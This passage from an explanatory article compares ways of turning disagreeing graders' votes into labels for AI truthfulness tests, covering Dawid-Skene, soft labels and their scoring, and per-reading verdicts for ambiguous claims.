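1. **Estimate the graders.** Take the current probabilities for the claims as given, and work out how often each grader mislabels true claims and false ones. The same probabilities give $\pi_k$.
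2. **Estimate the claims.** Take those error rates as given, and use Bayes' rule to recompute each claim's probabilities from the labels $y_{ij}$ it received:

$$\Pr(z_i=k)\propto \pi_k\prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

The steps repeat until the numbers settle.

A model that accounts for each grader's error rates can overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two graders choose one label and a third chooses the other. If the labels are "true" and "false", only 20% of claims in the example are true. The two graders who write "true" do so for 75% and 65% of true claims, but also for 40% and 30% of false ones. The third grader, who writes "false", is more reliable, doing so for 80% of false claims and only 10% of true ones. The weight for "true" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the weight for "false" is 0.8 ×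 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Dividing the first weight by the sum of both gives the claim only an 11% chance of being true, although two of the three graders accepted it.

This is an advantage when graders differ in skill, but the method has no place for a claim with two meanings. Every claim has exactly one true label, so a grader who writes the other one must have made an error. Suppose five graders agree on 90 of 100 claims, of which 60 are true and 30 false. The other ten are about productivity. The same three graders always mark them true and the same two always mark them false, because they read the word differently. The method then gives:

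| | Estimated share of true claims that the two graders reject | Probability that a productivity claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 60% |
| After one round | 9% | 91% |
| After two rounds | 13% | 99.9% |

After two rounds, the method assigns near certainty to its answer without any new evidence. It has counted the two graders' consistent reading as error and used the resulting error rate to discount their labels.

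### Keeping the split

A soft label stores the votes as proportions, in this case 0.6 for "true" and 0.4 for "false". Researchers often score predictions against it with cross-entropy. If $p$ is the soft label and $q$ the prediction, the loss is

$$H(p,q)=-p_{\text{true}}\ln q_{\text{true}}-p_{\text{false}}\ln q_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose one AI grader gives the claim a probability of 0.6 of being true and another gives it 0.99. Both are right according to the majority label, but their losses against the soft label are very different:

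$$-0.6\ln 0.6-0.4\ln 0.4\approx 0.67$$

$$-0.6\ln 0.99-0.4\ln 0.01\approx 1.85$$

A lower loss is better, and the lowest possible loss for this claim is 0.67. Nearly all of the second grader's loss comes from giving only 1% probability to a label that two of the five people chose.

A soft label based on five votes is imprecise. If the graders are a random sample from a large group, the share of that group who would say "true" could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

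### Which tasks have researchers tested?

Uma and colleagues compared training methods on six datasets, two for classifying images and one each for tagging parts of speech, deciding whether a phrase refers to something new, finding medical relations in text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best method depended on how they scored the models. Training on soft labels nearly always did best when they scored against soft labels, and training on expert labels usually did best when they scored against expert labels. An exception was a set of images with about 50 good-quality votes each, where training on soft labels did better even against the expert labels.

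Soft labels also generally matched or beat single labels made from the same votes. But they did not improve accuracy on three tasks with only two possible labels. Uma and colleagues suggest that a model may be better off "taking a stand" on such tasks. Many truthfulness tests also have only two labels.

Several of the same researchers run LeWiDi (Learning with Disagreements), a series of competitions that began in 2021. The second edition, described in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023), covered only subjective tasks, such as judging whether tweets were offensive, hateful or misogynistic. The organisers used cross-entropy as the main score because they didn't think they could assume a "truth" for such questions. For one dataset, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three other people labelled tweets about Brexit and immigration. Whenever the two groups disagreed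 completely, the immigrants saw hate speech and the others didn't. The dataset's single label for a three–three tie was chosen at random, so the soft label is clearly more informative there.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. The organisers replaced cross-entropy, which earlier work had found counterintuitive. For instance, a perfect prediction has a loss of 0.67 on the three–two claim but 0 on a unanimous one. For tasks with separate categories, they used Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual proportions. A perfect prediction therefore always scores 0, and the prediction of 0.99 scores 0.39 + 0.39 = 0.78.

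Teams could also predict how each individual annotator would label an item. The three best systems built their soft labels from these individual predictions. On the two datasets where annotators explained their labels, the explanations also helped, probably because they show how a person understood the item.

### Does training on soft labels help?

Recent experiments train one copy of a model on soft labels and another on "hard" labels, usually the majority vote. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this for three tasks in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, and Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) did it for images in *Same Target, Different Basins*. An earlier study, *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* by Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), used texts about COVID-19. The scores are accuracy for the first four rows and F1 for the last two:

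| Task | Study | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Singh and colleagues | 51.8 | 55.3 |
| How polite is a text? | Singh and colleagues | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| What does an ambiguous image show? | Singh and colleagues | 78.5 | 78.1 |
| What does an image show? | Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| What is a tweet's stance on COVID vaccines? | Wu and colleagues | 66.9 | 68.7 |
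| What is the topic of a debunked COVID claim? | Wu and colleagues | 65.2 | 67.7 |

Soft labels improve a model's accuracy only slightly or not at all. They do more to bring its probabilities closer to people's votes. Singh and colleagues measure this gap with KL divergence, which is cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value, and report that soft labels reduce it by 32% on average. That figure seems too high, because their results show reductions of 32% for images, 16% for politeness and 13% for sentence pairs, an average of about 20%.

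Soft labels record how annotators' votes split, but collecting new votes can also change the majority label. Some of the accuracy gains in earlier studies may therefore have come from better majority labels rather than from recording the split. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had people relabel images of digits. The top label changed for about 3% of handwritten digits and 33% of artificially ambiguous ones. To separate the two effects, they compared soft labels with majority labels made from the same new votes. Soft labels still improved accuracy, but the larger benefit was better-calibrated probabilities on difficult images.

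With five votes per image, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh got a lower loss by showing the model one person's vote at a time than by using soft labels. Over five passes, the model might see "cat" three times and "dog" twice for the same image. Measured against the full set of human votes, the loss was 0.556 to 0.565, compared with 0.586 for soft labels. They ran each comparison only five times, too few for significance after correcting for the number of comparisons. With all the votes available, the two approaches were about equal, and majority labels were much worse (0.728, compared with 0.510 for soft labels). These results are a reason to keep the individual votes rather than go back to the majority label.

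Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024) were also limited by having only a few votes per text when they tested soft labels for hate speech in *CROWD-CALIBRATOR*. F1 hardly changed, and the model often remained confident on texts that divided people. They argue that three to five votes are too few to learn how a larger group would split.

None of these experiments tests whether a claim is true. Wu and colleagues use related material, but their labels record a text's topic or stance, and they tested only on items with confident, agreed labels. *ViClaim* (2025) uses soft labels to detect claims in videos, not to check them. AmbiFC uses factual claims, but its graders judged whether a Wikipedia passage supported a claim. The evidence for soft labels therefore comes mostly from tasks where matching people's judgements is a large part of the goal.

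### Facts don't depend on votes

Measuring truthfulness has a different goal from measuring offensiveness. If most people think a tweet is offensive, that is strong evidence that it is, and perhaps all there is to know. But the claim that humans use only 10% of their brains is false even if most people believe it.

Suppose 70% of graders believe the false claim about brains. Its soft label is 0.7, so a model that repeats the claim scores 0.7 and a model that denies it scores 0.3. Cross-entropy also penalizes a model for knowing that the claim is false. A model that gives the claim a 2% chance of being true has a loss of about 2.74, while one that matches the public's 70% has a loss of 0.61. Adding graders would not fix this, because it only makes the estimate of public opinion more precise. Training a model on this score would teach it to repeat popular errors.

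Resolving the disagreement by vote doesn't necessarily help:

| Graders who believe the myth | Credit under majority vote | Credit under soft labels | Credit it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |

Soft labels do better than majority vote when a misconception is widespread and worse when it is less common, but they are wrong in both cases. Dawid–Skene can fail too. Passonneau and Carpenter note that two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing, and that the method can't recover the truth if too many annotators always give the wrong answer. If most graders believe the same several myths, the method will estimate high error rates for the few who know better.

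Mistakes that graders share are a practical problem for soft labels. The first graders of the medical answers in MDHJudgments caught only about 20% of the errors, so soft labels made from their votes would often have put most of the weight on "no error" for sections that contained an error.

Singh and colleagues go beyond the evidence on factual claims when they write that, on genuinely uncertain data, "the annotation distribution is the ground truth". This is reasonable for politeness, but votes on a factual claim show only what people think, and someone still has to check whether those people are right. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) raises a related objection, that soft scores measure how well a model matches people and not how good its decisions are. It also cites a 2025 study in which soft labels and separate votes beat more complex training methods,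 so its objection applies to the scoring, not to keeping the votes.

### Judging the truth of each reading

Graders' votes are good evidence of what people mean by a word, though they can't settle facts about the brain. An evaluator can therefore use graders' disagreement to find out how people understand a claim, then check whether the claim is true under each reading. None of the studies above describes this procedure for truthfulness tests, so the worked example below is analysis rather than a tested method.

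Let $w_r$ be the share of people who take a claim in reading $r$, and $v_r$ the share of those people who believe it. Let $t_r$ be 1 if the evidence shows that the claim is true on that reading and 0 if it shows that the claim is false. A soft label averages beliefs, while the alternative averages verdicts:

$$\text{soft label}=\sum_r w_r v_r \qquad\qquad \text{reading by reading}=\sum_r w_r t_r$$

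The claim about brains has only one reading. Its soft label is 0.7, but it gets 0 when each reading is scored separately, because that method gives no credit for a misconception, however popular it is.

For "Remote work usually raises productivity", suppose that 60% of people take "productivity" to mean output per worker and 40% take it to mean output per hour. The evaluator has defined "usually" as more than half of cases. The evidence is the hypothetical data on ten firms:

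| Reading | Share of people | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per worker | 60% | Rose at seven of the ten firms | true |
| Output per hour | 40% | Fell at all ten firms | false |

The score is 0.6. If home working were so popular that 90% of each group believed the claim, the soft label would be 0.9, but the score would still be 0.6. The claim is true in one sense and false in the other, rather than "60% true", so the evaluator should store both verdicts along with the average.

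Uma and colleagues make a similar distinction for pairs of sentences. They argue that one sentence can't both follow and not follow from another, so they attribute this kind of disagreement to difficulty, not ambiguity. In one of their examples, the text says that the editor of the newspaper Al Jumhoria "was appointed" Iraq's ambassador to India, and the claim is that Al Jumhoria "is" the ambassador. They think people disagreed because the text doesn't establish whether the editor had started the job. But some people may count an appointed ambassador as the ambassador already, and others may have rejected the claim because it literally names the newspaper. The argument that there is only one right answer works once everyone agrees what the claim means.

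Some ambiguities don't need resolving. In a dialogue that Uma and colleagues quote, someone asks for an engine to be hooked to a boxcar and for "it" to be sent to Corning. "It" could mean the engine or the boxcar, but both go to Corning either way because they are hooked together. Similarly, if "usually" required eight firms in ten, the remote-work claim would be false on both readings of "productivity", and the evaluator could ignore the ambiguity.

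Finding a claim's possible readings is the harder part. Uma and colleagues describe a study in which 18 students annotated the same dialogue and could mark expressions as ambiguous. Sometimes the students chose different, equally valid interpretations of an expression that none of them had marked. Evaluators should therefore ask graders directly about ambiguity, but also look for different readings in their votes and written reasons. They can then ask graders about each reading separately. Pavlovic and colleagues asked "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit because survey research shows that people given a "select all that apply" list tend to pick the first plausible option and consider the rest less carefully. Separate questions would also be a sensible way to collect response sets.

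The evaluator also has to decide whose reading counts. Economists and the general public may use "productivity" differently, so changing the group of graders could change the weights. Vague words like "usually" still need a cut-off.

Checking several readings also costs more. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), a benchmark of claims from AI answers, puts the cost of human checking at about $7.50 per claim. Checking two readings could nearly double that, though one search will often find the evidence for both. It makes sense to check several readings only when careful graders read a claim differently and the verdict depends on the reading.

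### Testing only clear questions

The alternative is to leave ambiguous material out. According to Uma and colleagues, Beata Beigman Klebanov and her co-authors argue that an evaluator can't fairly assess a model on items with low agreement, and so should remove them from the test or at least score them separately.

If every question has one clear answer, the evaluator can check that answer against good sources and doesn't need to ask what most people believe. Different graders will also usually give the same score, so a small difference between two models is more likely to be real. For example, agreement between AI graders was 98.2% on Calderon and colleagues' short questions.

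*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* achieved high agreement with little filtering. Its annotators marked only 20 of 1,913 claims as unclear, and the researchers dropped those. Two more people relabelled 50 claims, and all three labels matched for 94% of them. This may overstate how clear the claims were, because the new annotators received the passage the original judgement relied on and didn't have to search for evidence. "Unclear" also covered only malformed or uninterpretable claims. The remote-work claim has two readings that are both easy to understand, so it would probably have been kept.

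Stricter filtering can remove many claims. In the VeriTrail study by Metropolitansky and Larson, graders agreed more on the claims that none of them marked as uncertain, but keeping only those would remove 44% of the claims. Filtering may also change which topics the test covers, because claims about dates and names are more likely to survive than claims about causes and feelings. A model could then do well on the filtered test and still often be wrong about why something happened.

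Testing only clear items can also make models look better than they would on a full set. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* cites ChaosNLI, a 2020 dataset with 100 votes on each item. Models were almost perfect on items with high agreement and no better than chance on items with low agreement. The chance-level results are partly due to the scoring, since a majority label is nearly arbitrary when people are evenly split. But a test with only the clear items would have missed those results entirely.

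For a headline score that compares models, removing ambiguous questions before the test is much safer than dropping ambiguous claims from long answers afterwards, which rewards vagueness. Filtering beforehand gives every model the same questions, and no model can affect which ones remain.

Evaluators don't have to throw the ambiguous items away. Seo and colleagues kept theirs as GrayFacts, and a truthfulness test could also have a second set of questions that invite ambiguous answers. Graders could then check whether a model makes its meaning clear and reward it for doing so, which they can't do on a test limited to clear questions. Given the data from the ten firms, a model could answer that weekly output per worker rose at seven while output per hour fell at all ten. Graders who read "productivity" differently could all mark that answer true, and it is more useful than "Remote work usually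 raises productivity".
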